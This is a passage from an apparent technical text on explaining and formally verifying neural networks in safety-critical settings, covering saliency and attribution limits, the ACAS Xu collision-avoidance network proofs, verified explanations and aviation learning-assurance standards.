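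MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, found a feature that was active where there were tropical cyclones. They measured the match with the F1 score, which is 1 if a feature marks all the cyclones and nothing else. The feature scored 0.48, while the best single number from the original list scored 0.01. They then strengthened and weakened the feature by up to 50% during forecasts of Hurricane Ida. The forecast hurricane became stronger or weaker along with the feature, although the largest increase made the storm grow in a physically impossible way.

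That experiment is better evidence than a match alone, because it shows that changing the feature changes the forecast. MacMillan and Ouellette also found features that are tied to GraphCast's computational grid and have little relation to the weather. These would interest an engineer most, since they may indicate a flaw in the network's design. Nobody has established whether they make the forecasts worse.

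#### Do the features belong to the model?

The features an engineer finds depend partly on the autoencoder. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same step of GraphCast, changing only the random starting point, and compared their features with records of 205 cyclones. Each autoencoder had a different best cyclone feature, with F1 scores from 0.345 to 0.512. In one autoencoder the best feature scored far higher than the next, while in another the top two scored almost the same. Across autoencoders, though, several features tracked each property of a cyclone, and a smaller group tracked both its position and its pressure. An engineer could therefore report that cyclone information is present at this step, but "feature 613 caused the error" might mean nothing to a colleague with a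 different autoencoder. Liu and colleagues add that a feature's match with cyclone records does not establish that GraphCast uses it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise more doubts in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial data from 3,200 known features and tried to recover those features with four types of autoencoder. In the more realistic of two settings, three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth type, which both GraphCast studies used, recovered 43%. Each type accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so a good reconstruction is little evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

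Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on language models, with some parts of the autoencoders fixed at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easily their features could be interpreted, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They did about as well as the fully trained ones when the researchers used features to edit the models' output (0.73 against 0.72). Weather models may behave differently, but repeating the hurricane experiment with a partly random autoencoder would show how much of the result depends on the learned feature.

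There is less evidence for image networks such as the cone detector. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) examined a network that names the aircraft type in a photograph and is right 92.2% of the time. Some features responded to recognisable parts, like the windows of business jets or the struts between a biplane's wings. Others were mixed, such as one that responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 but sometimes to the area around its engines. In the cone case, a feature that responded to both rotor mounts and cones would have been a valuable clue, but an engineer might have dismissed it as another mixed feature.

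### Maps that stay the same when the model changes

A saliency map can look convincing but contain almost no information about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test for this problem. Researchers make a map for the trained network, replace the weights with random numbers and make the map again. The random network has learned nothing, so if the two maps look alike, the map cannot help anyone debug the trained one. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so any change in the weights changes the explanation. A second test compares the trained network's map with the map from a network trained on shuffled labels.

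Cima and colleagues report that the plain gradient method and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's later layers, passed these tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a variant of the gradient method that keeps only positive contributions, which makes the maps look cleaner.

The failure may have been due as much to the test images as to the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures, highlighting the right object for the trained network and producing a visibly different map for one with random weights. Researchers have since applied the 2018 tests to object detectors, the kind of network that mistook the cone. An engineer should run the tests on her own network and images, and treat a pass as a minimum, because a method can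 respond to the weights and still give the wrong reason for a prediction.

Cima and colleagues suggest choosing methods by similar tests and by whether the maps are brightest around the objects and dark elsewhere. The second criterion is risky for an engineer looking for faults. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, a faithful map is brightest on the snow, and the engineer might reject a method that would have shown her the problem.

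Another weakness of saliency maps is that they can show where the evidence is in an image without showing which label it supports. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, illustrated this with a photograph of a husky. The maps for "husky" and "flute" highlighted much the same parts of the dog.

### What attribution scores cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods have a limit that better software cannot remove. The proof covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if the model just adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's score depends only on its own effect.

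The reason is easiest to see in a model with only one input. Completeness then requires the score to equal today's output minus the average output over the baseline. If both are 12, the score is 0, whether the output near today's input is rising, falling or flat. Neural networks are flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with any score, so an engineer can't infer the local behaviour from the score alone.

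Bilodeau and colleagues express this in terms of statistical tests. Suppose an engineer uses the scores to decide whether an output depends on a certain input. Sensitivity is the probability that she notices a dependence that exists, and specificity is the probability that she correctly reports that there is none, each taken for the model on which she does worst. They proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

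She could do as well by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

The theorem covers only the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the scores on the kinds of networks people actually train. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods such as the gradient and LIME sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did on images.

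The proposed remedy is to define the question precisely and then run the model many times. To find out whether shadows affect braking, for example, an engineer removes them from 200 scenes and counts how often the braking decision changes. Attribution scores can help her choose which inputs to test first, but a high score does not establish that an input changed the decision. This is one reason a ranking of inputs cannot settle the cause of an accident.

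#### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit, which applies when inputs are correlated. Their example is a credit model that uses a person's income and debt-to-income ratio. The two inputs supply much of the same information, and chance during training determines which one the model relies on more. If the model were retrained 20 times on the same data, income could rank as the most important input in about half of the runs. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found this instability in 68% of them.

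Their work mainly concerns rankings for a whole model, but it matters to anyone who compares explanations before and after a correction. Suppose the engineer corrects some labels and retrains, and the input she was worried about drops from first place to third. The same might have happened if she had retrained without correcting anything. She can check by retraining several times on the old data and seeing how much the ranking changes between runs.

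Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models, which reduces such reversals to below 1% and shows equally important inputs as tied. The average is a good guide to what the data support, but it describes a group of models, and the engineer has to explain the one that braked for a shadow.

#### Methods that disagree

Different methods can also give different explanations for the same model and image. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared how several methods rank the parts of an image. The rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001. Those from LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90.

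Agreement between LIME and that version of SHAP is weaker evidence than it seems, because both score whole patches of an image and may share the same mistakes. An engineer who tries five methods and keeps the map that fits her theory learns very little, so she should choose the method before she sees the maps.

### Using a model that people can read

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should avoid these problems by using models that people can read, instead of explaining unreadable ones. If a short explanation of a complicated model were always right, developers could use the explanation as the model. But a short explanation has to leave something out, so in some cases it will be wrong about what the model does.

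A readable model also makes corrections easier. In the small decision tree that brakes below 1.9 s on a dry road, an engineer can find the branch that gave a wrong output, see every other situation it affects, and change its threshold without retraining the model or altering the other branches.

The objection to readable models is that they are less accurate at some tasks. Delseny and colleagues describe linear models as easy to interpret but poor at problems that are complex or have very many inputs, and neural networks as effective with many inputs. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, also state that black-box models outperform interpretable substitutes in science and engineering, but favour simple models where the aim is to understand a mechanism.

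Both sides can be right, because they tend to have different data in mind. Rudin works on health care, criminology and power networks, where an input is often a meaningful quantity such as a person's age. In an image, however, a single pixel means nothing by itself, and no short list of rules about pixels will find a helicopter. For such data, Rudin's group has designed networks that compare a new input with typical examples, called prototypes, that people can inspect. But Cima and colleagues note that the comparison still takes place inside a neural network, so an engineer can see which prototype matched but can't follow why.

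Developers can often limit a learned network, which engineers can't read, to the task that needs it, as in the design for the waste-store robot. If the network finds obstacles and a written rule determines when to brake, the engineer can see at once whether the network detected an obstacle that wasn't there or the rule produced the wrong response to a real one.

A project can measure how much accuracy it loses by using a readable model. As an illustration, if a decision tree errs in 1.2% of test scenes and a neural network in 1.1%, the tree is probably the better choice because its errors are much easier to correct. The network's advantage is hard to give up if the tree errs in 9% of scenes and the network still errs in only 1.1%.

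### Planting a fault to test the method

Engineers have no log of a network's reasons to check an explanation against, but they can create a reason themselves. For example, they could test whether an explanation of the braking network is faithful in four steps.

1. The engineers add a small grey square to the corner of most training images labelled "brake" and to none of the others. They train 20 networks on these images and 20 on the originals.
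2. They check that the fault took hold. If adding the square to an empty road raises the output from 0.05 to 0.90, the network relies on it.
3. They give the explanations for all 40 networks to colleagues who don't know what the fault is or which networks have it.
4. They count how many of the faulty networks the colleagues identify, and how many sound ones they wrongly suspect.

The number of sound networks the colleagues wrongly suspect is as important as the number of faulty ones they catch. If they suspect 15 of the 20 faulty networks but also 14 of the 20 sound ones, the method barely helps them tell the two apart. In practice, they would send engineers to repair data that had nothing wrong with it.

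The colleagues also must not know the fault beforehand, because an engineer diagnosing a real fault doesn't know what to look for. Someone who is looking for a grey square will notice a faint glow in the corner of a saliency map that an engineer without this knowledge could miss.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image networks that verifiably relied on a planted signal, then tested three ways of explaining them: feature attribution, rankings of training examples, and a method that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names. None was effective when the user did not know the signal in advance. The methods did worst with signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also raised false alarms about networks that did not rely on the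 signal.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some of them may reveal unknown faults. Because the two results differ, an engineer has good reason to test a method on her own network before relying on it.

She should plant several faults that resemble the ones she fears. A grey square is easy to see on a map because it is small and stays in one place. Blur covers the whole background, and a wrong label doesn't change the image. A realistic test for the cone detector would be to paint the same triangular shape on one type of aircraft in the training images and see whether the explanations lead someone to it.

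## Proving properties of a network and of its explanations

Planted faults test an explanation method only on the faults and images that engineers think to try. A proof covers every input in a stated range, as it did for the software of Paris Metro line 14. Engineers have built aircraft collision avoidance systems from written rules, computed tables and neural networks, so these systems are a good case for studying how much of that assurance engineers can recover for a network.

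### Rules, tables and networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. The current version, TCAS II, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. People wrote its logic as rules. In outline, the system divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed and issues an instruction if the result is below a limit, which varies from 15 to 35 seconds with altitude. An engineer can explain the instruction from the rule and the readings, as with the hand-written braking rule.

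ACAS X, the system meant to succeed it, works from what Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe as a large numeric table. Engineers wrote down how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then calculated an expected cost for every advisory a in every situation s on a grid:

J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min J(s′, a′).

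Here c is the immediate cost and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum runs over all possible next situations, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available then. The system gives the advisory with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 points and a turn costs 5 (the numbers are illustrative). If the probability of a collision is 0.002 when the aircraft flies straight, the expected cost of flying straight is 20 points. If a turn lowers the probability to 0.0001, its expected cost is 5 + 1 = 6 points, so the system advises the turn. If the engineers had set the cost of a turn at 25, the system would not have advised it.

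Nobody wrote a reason for any single entry in the table. An entry advises a turn only because a turn had the lowest expected cost under the model. RTCA and EUROCAE, the bodies behind DO-178C, still published standards for the airliner version in 2018 and for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, in 2020. People could examine the model and the costs, recalculate any entry and test the table in simulated encounters. A network's lack of such reasons therefore need not rule it out either. But acceptance does not prove safety, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that researchers had shown the original proposal for ACAS X to be unsafe.

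The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, *Reluplex*, 2017). The system picks a network according to the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. The network uses the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds to score five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed). As with the table, the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

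| | TCAS II | ACAS Xu table | ACAS Xu networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did people write? | The rules | A model of aircraft motion and a list of costs | The same model and costs, and a training program |
| Why this advisory? | The time was below the limit. | It had the lowest expected cost. | It had the lowest score. |
| What can engineers check it against? | Written requirements | The model and the costs | The table, and any property they write down |

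Compressing the table loses some of its information. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes a hybrid design called Safety Net, which keeps the compressed data correct by not relying on networks alone.

### Bounds and case splitting

Engineers can prove properties of a network before it enters service because its weights are frozen. A network that keeps learning in operation must be verified while it runs, as Zhang and Li (2019) point out in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, a review of 83 papers.

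The ACAS Xu networks consist of weighted sums and a function called a ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. Without the ReLUs, each network would be a single linear formula that is easy to check. Verification is difficult because we don't know which ReLUs will receive positive inputs.

A very small network can compute the difference between two numbers:

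|x₁ − x₂| = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. An upper bound of 2 does not prove the property. The true maximum is 1 because the two ReLUs are never both positive, but the method calculates each ReLU's range separately.

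Splitting into cases solves the problem. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU is 0 and the output is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds for every input. If the engineer had tried to prove a limit of 0.9, the search would have returned a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases a verifier must check. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which makes up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Verifiers are still practical because they can avoid considering both cases for most ReLUs. If the bounds on a ReLU's input show that it is always positive, only one case remains for that ReLU.

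Better bounds also help. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both ReLUs in the small network gives

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the engineer gets the exact maximum without splitting. Leading verifiers calculate linear bounds like this one and split a ReLU only where the bounds are too loose, a procedure called branch and bound.

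### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on ten properties of the early ACAS Xu networks. The table lists seven of them, with the total computing time each row took in 2017.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
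| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score. | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties for different situations). | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right". | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the advisory is never a strong turn. | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
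| If they are far apart vertically and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict". | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The researchers in effect rejected one of the two false properties. They decided that the 35 networks were behaving acceptably, because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away. The counterexample to the other property, "weak left", was an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and they planned to correct the error by retraining.

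Conventional projects can have wrong requirements too, but here the networks came before the properties, and ten properties leave most of the networks' advisories unconstrained. A proof therefore restores one of the connections found in conventional software, between a written requirement and what the program does on every input the requirement covers. It doesn't explain what a particular weight is for or show whether the list of properties is complete.

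### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. A network can satisfy all of them and still issue advisories that lead two aircraft to collide, because the outcome depends on how the aircraft respond and on which advisories follow. To rule out a collision, researchers have to verify the network and the aircraft's motion together, which is called closed-loop verification.

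*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) did this under assumptions that favoured the networks. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft turned as soon as it received an advisory, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. Bak and Tran started from near mid-air collisions, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards. They calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

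Bak and Tran usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collision happened again when they replayed the encounter without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran searched the networks and not the original table, so the fault could lie in the compression or in the table's own advice.

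The rounded system could be proved safe only in narrower conditions. With the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, it was safe in all 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes to check. At 964 feet per second, another collision was found.

Simulation would have been a poor substitute. Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. When Bak and Tran ran batches of that size with random starting positions, the batches averaged 17 collisions if the aircraft stayed at the same altitude. If one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other, the average was only 0.07, so most of those batches had no collisions.

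Results for related networks are also mixed. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that some networks inspired by ACAS X were safe if the aircraft's motion stayed within certain bounds, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed the bounds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* proves that some networks that advise climbs and descents are safe for level flight, with each proof taking about 20 minutes. Another network told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then advised a descent at that rate when descending was unsafe.

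### How large a network verifiers can take on

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the annual competition between verifiers still includes the ten ACAS Xu properties, as 186 separate checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition limited each tool to 116 seconds per check.

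The 2026 competition also included far larger networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

| Network | Weights and other parameters | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (each network) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
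| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The organisers set these sizes, and a tool may time out on any of them. The properties also get weaker as the networks grow. An ACAS Xu property covers a large region of possible encounters, while a VGG16 property covers tiny changes to one photograph, sometimes to a single pixel. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, which depends most on how many ReLUs the bounds leave undecided.

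An engineer also has to trust the verifier. She can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but she has no such simple test for a result of "proved". Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that its proofs were therefore not fully guaranteed. The competition's organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They also include problems with hidden counterexamples, which expose a bug in any tool that reports a proof. Such tests matter more now that AI writes verifiers. Over two months, researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026.

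### Proving that an explanation is sufficient

The same tools can prove something about an explanation of one output. A set of inputs is provably sufficient if fixing them at their present values fixes the output, whatever the other inputs do. Written out, a set S is sufficient for the output f(x) if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S.

The explanation should also be minimal, meaning that removing any input from S would lose the guarantee. In collision avoidance, for example, the distance and the two angles might be enough to guarantee "strong right", whatever the speeds.

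Suppose a system sounds an alarm if 2a + b + c is at least 3, where each input is 0 or 1, and all three are now 1. Fixing a and b at 1 keeps the sum at 3 or more, so the alarm sounds whatever c is. The same holds for fixing a and c. Fixing b and c is not enough, because the sum falls to 2 if a becomes 0. Fixing only a is not enough either, because the sum falls to 2 if b and c both become 0. The alarm has two equally correct minimal explanations, {a, b} and {a, c}. Shapley values, measured from a baseline of zeros, would give a two thirds of the credit and b and c one sixth each. An engineer could not tell from those scores that fixing a and either one of the other inputs is enough to guarantee the alarm.

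To find a sufficient set for a network, a program goes through the inputs one at a time. It uses the verifier to check whether the output would stay the same if this input varied along with all the inputs already removed from the explanation. If the verifier proves that it would, the program removes this input too. Otherwise, the input stays. A picture of 784 pixels can need hundreds of these proofs.

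For images, researchers usually let the other pixels change by at most ε, rather than take any value. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, sped up the search by testing pixels in groups and reusing work from earlier proofs. The table gives average results for handwritten digits, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Pixels in the explanation, out of 784 | Time per image |
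|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Three-layer image network | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| Seven-layer image network | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

An engineer learns little from an explanation that contains 457 of 784 pixels. The growth comes partly from the larger ε and partly from the verifier. In the largest network, the verifier found a change of label for only 207 of the 457 pixels. It ran out of time on the other 249 or so, which the network may not need.

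De Palma and colleagues therefore report the two groups separately. In one example, the pixels with a proven effect traced an understandable change that would turn the digit into another one. Computing an explanation under the older definition, which includes every undecided pixel, took about four hours per image on this network and found no pixels with a proven effect.

The order in which the program tries the pixels also affects the size of the explanation. For the same network and images, different orders gave averages of between 429 and 552 pixels. All of these explanations are sufficient, just as {a, b} and {a, c} are. A proof of sufficiency is stronger evidence of faithfulness than any saliency map provides, because it covers every change within the limit. But it doesn't establish that the network used those pixels for a good reason or cover larger changes, such as a hand over part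 of the digit.

### Asking a controller questions

A person may want a general description, in words, of how a controller behaves. Bayani and Mitsch (2020) built a program called Fanoos to provide one. They tried it on a controller that balances a double pendulum and on a model of processor use. The user can ask when the controller does something, what it does in a certain situation, or when a situation and an action occur together. For example, a user might ask an aircraft controller, "When do you advise a strong right turn?"

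Fanoos divides the possible inputs into boxes, such as distances from 5,000 to 10,000 feet combined with speeds from 600 to 800 feet per second. It passes each box through the network to get bounds on the output, keeps the boxes that could produce a strong right turn, and splits those that need closer analysis. It then searches a list of terms supplied in advance, such as "close" or "approaching from the left", for a short combination that describes the boxes. If no term fits, it gives the numbers. The user can ask for a more or less abstract answer.

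Fanoos's answer may include situations in which the controller would not turn right, but it includes every situation in which the controller would. A certifier could use this guarantee to rule out a dangerous action, but a pilot might find the answer too broad. If the pilot adds "usually" to the question, Fanoos bases its answer on samples and omits rare cases, so the answer is no longer guaranteed to be complete. Both modes depend on named inputs, because a list of boxes over pixel values would not help anyone.

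### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Engineers can also train a simpler model to imitate the network, which is called distillation. They run the network on many situations, record its advisories and fit a decision tree to them. The tree is easy to check because each of its endpoints covers a box of inputs. A program can prove that the tree never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and directly ahead by checking that no endpoint with that advisory has a box that overlaps with that situation. The work grows with the number of endpoints instead of doubling with every ReLU.

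A decision tree must either lose accuracy or grow larger. Suppose the right rule is to turn when the distance divided by the closing speed is below 30 s. As the closing speed rises from 900 to 1,200 feet per second, the right distance for turning rises from 27,000 to 36,000 feet. A tree with one branch for this range must use 36,000 feet to avoid ever turning too late, so at 900 feet per second it turns 9,000 feet too early. Ten branches would reduce the error to 900 feet. If the right distance depended on four inputs and each needed 40 ranges, the tree could have 40⁴, or about 2.6 million, endpoints, which a computer could still check but a person could not read.

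The value of a proof about the tree also depends on which model the aircraft uses. If the tree replaces the network, the proof applies to the system in use, but the tree's advice is cruder. If the tree only explains the network, the proof establishes nothing about the network. Even a tree that agrees with the network in 99% of test situations may differ from it in a situation that leads to a collision.

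A verifier can close this gap if it proves how far apart the two models can be. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark with a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway and a simpler model made of linear pieces. On each piece, the verifier has to prove that

Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U,

where Ax + b is the simple model's output, f(x) is the network's, and L and U are the allowed errors. If the simple model steers 2.0 degrees to the left and the proven error is at most 0.3 degrees either way, the network steers between 1.7 and 2.3 degrees to the left. Engineers can then prove a property of the simple model, with this margin, and apply it to the network.

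Bak and Tran's rounding also makes a controller checkable. If the rounding stays in the finished system, the network can receive only a finite number of distinct inputs, and a computer can run it on all of them. The network then behaves like a large lookup table, which is what the networks were meant to replace. The method works for networks of any size and type, as long as they have few input variables, but it usually reduces performance slightly.

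### No specification for a pedestrian

Engineers working on collision avoidance can specify that two aircraft must never be at the same altitude within 500 feet of each other, using the same quantities that the network receives as input. Nobody can write a corresponding formula over pixel values for a network that decides whether a picture contains a pedestrian. This is a greater obstacle than the size of the network, because even a perfect verifier can only prove a property that someone has specified.

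Engineers can only partly specify how some learned models should behave. For the component-life networks in the competition, Collins Aerospace wrote properties such as monotonicity, which limits whether the prediction may rise or fall when certain inputs change. Engineers know enough about wear to state a few such rules, but not enough to calculate the right answer for every set of readings.

For pictures, researchers mostly prove local robustness. They take a picture that a person has labelled and prove that the network's label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than ε. The person's label replaces the missing definition, but only for that picture and its near copies. If the picture shows a pedestrian, the proof does not cover the same pedestrian seen from behind. A network can also be provably robust around a picture that it labels wrongly.

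Even this limited guarantee can be hard to obtain. For one benchmark in the 2025 competition, researchers shrank two image networks and trained them to resist small changes to the input so that verifiers might succeed. The networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the property allowed each pixel to change by at most one brightness step out of 255.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the images. In another benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier must prove that the network under test estimates the distance correctly for a range of these inputs. This property, too, concerns a quantity that engineers can name. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and the generator also learned from examples.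 If a pedestrian generator's examples included no one in a wheelchair, a proof covering every pedestrian it can produce would leave out wheelchair users, as the dictionary definition does.

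## Giving a certifier grounds to accept the whole model

A certifier cannot demand a proof that a network detects every pedestrian, because nobody can define a pedestrian in a formula. She needs other grounds for relying on the model as a whole. Civil aviation authorities have a settled list of evidence for conventional software and are drafting another for learned models, so we can compare the two item by item.

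### Where the trace stops

The code that runs one layer of a network is only a few lines long. For each neuron, it multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results and replaces the sum with 0 if it is negative. An engineer can trace these lines to a requirement to calculate the layer correctly. But the same lines could run a network that finds runways or one that finds cats. Only the weights differ, and nobody chose each weight to meet a particular requirement.

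Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls DO-178C's traceability objectives irrelevant to networks for this reason. Cofer works for Collins Aerospace, a US avionics maker that has taken one of its own networks to the FAA. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) adds that an engineer also cannot trace the weights back to the requirements they serve.

Structural coverage fails for a neural network because every input goes through the same calculation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage. Suppose the program uses the single decision "if the sum is negative" for every neuron. Almost any picture makes some sums negative and others positive, so one picture runs every statement and makes the decision come out both ways. Because the decision has only one condition,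 the same picture also satisfies MC/DC, the coverage measure for level A. Coverage of a network hardly ever falls short of 100%, so the certifier can no longer use a shortfall to detect missing requirements or unrequested code.

### Learning assurance

EASA's substitute is learning assurance. Developers plan and document work to show that they found and corrected the errors in their data and training, and that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, including on new inputs.

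Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds another V, which makes a W. In the draft standard's version, the engineers go through these steps:

1. They write requirements for the learned component, including its ODD.
2. They write requirements for the data, then collect, label and check the data.
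3. They train the model and verify it on data they did not use for training.
4. They convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft, using conventional methods.
5. They check that the converted model still behaves like the trained one, and test it in the complete system.

A data requirement for a network that finds runways might be 2,000 landings on wet runways and at most one wrong label in 500 (the numbers are illustrative). During the conversion step, engineers often round the weights to save memory, which changes the outputs slightly. Under EASA's objective LM-06, they should show that such changes do not make the model worse.

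For a learned model, the trace takes a different form, running from the requirement to the data, the training run and the exact version of the model. An engineer who finds a fault can look up which images and settings produced that version, but not which weight caused the fault.

| What the certifier asks | Conventional software | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Where did this behaviour come from? | Trace from requirement to code | Trace from requirement to data, training run and model version |
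| How thorough were the tests? | Share of the code that the tests ran | Share of the ODD that the test data cover |
| Does it do anything nobody asked for? | Search for code without a requirement | Tests between, around and beyond the training examples |
| Does it give the right output? | Pass or fail for each requirement | Error rate on independent data, with a confidence limit |
| Does the aircraft run what the engineers verified? | Tests on the aircraft's computer | Comparison of the converted model with the trained one |

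Cofer separates three kinds of test for unintended behaviour. Generalisation tests use inputs that lie within the ODD but between the training examples. Stability tests change a known example slightly and check that the output does not change sharply. Robustness tests use inputs near the edge of the ODD, such as a roll angle of 59 degrees for Daedalean's aircraft detector, whose limit is 60 degrees.

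The weakest entry in the table is the coverage of the ODD. Engineers can count lines of code, but there is no agreed way to measure how much of the weather, light and terrain a set of images covers. EASA made this one of the tasks of its MLEAP research project. The FAA and Daedalean tried the whole process on a camera system that guides small aircraft to a runway. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that in flight tests the system found runways it had trained on and others it had not.

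Changing the model after approval is harder than changing code. When programmers correct one function, they can often show that the rest of the program is unaffected, but after retraining a network, engineers have to repeat all their tests. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi developer Joby Aviation said on an industry panel that regulators and industry still had to define how to update a model safely (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

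### How much a test set can show

Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 10,000 independent test cases, an observed error of 1.0%. The true error, meaning the rate over all the cases the network could meet, may be higher because the engineers may have drawn an easy sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely this is. If e is the true error, ê the observed error and n the number of cases, then

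P(e − ê ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05. Solving for t gives

t = √(ln 20 / 2n) = √(3.00 / 20,000) = 0.012.

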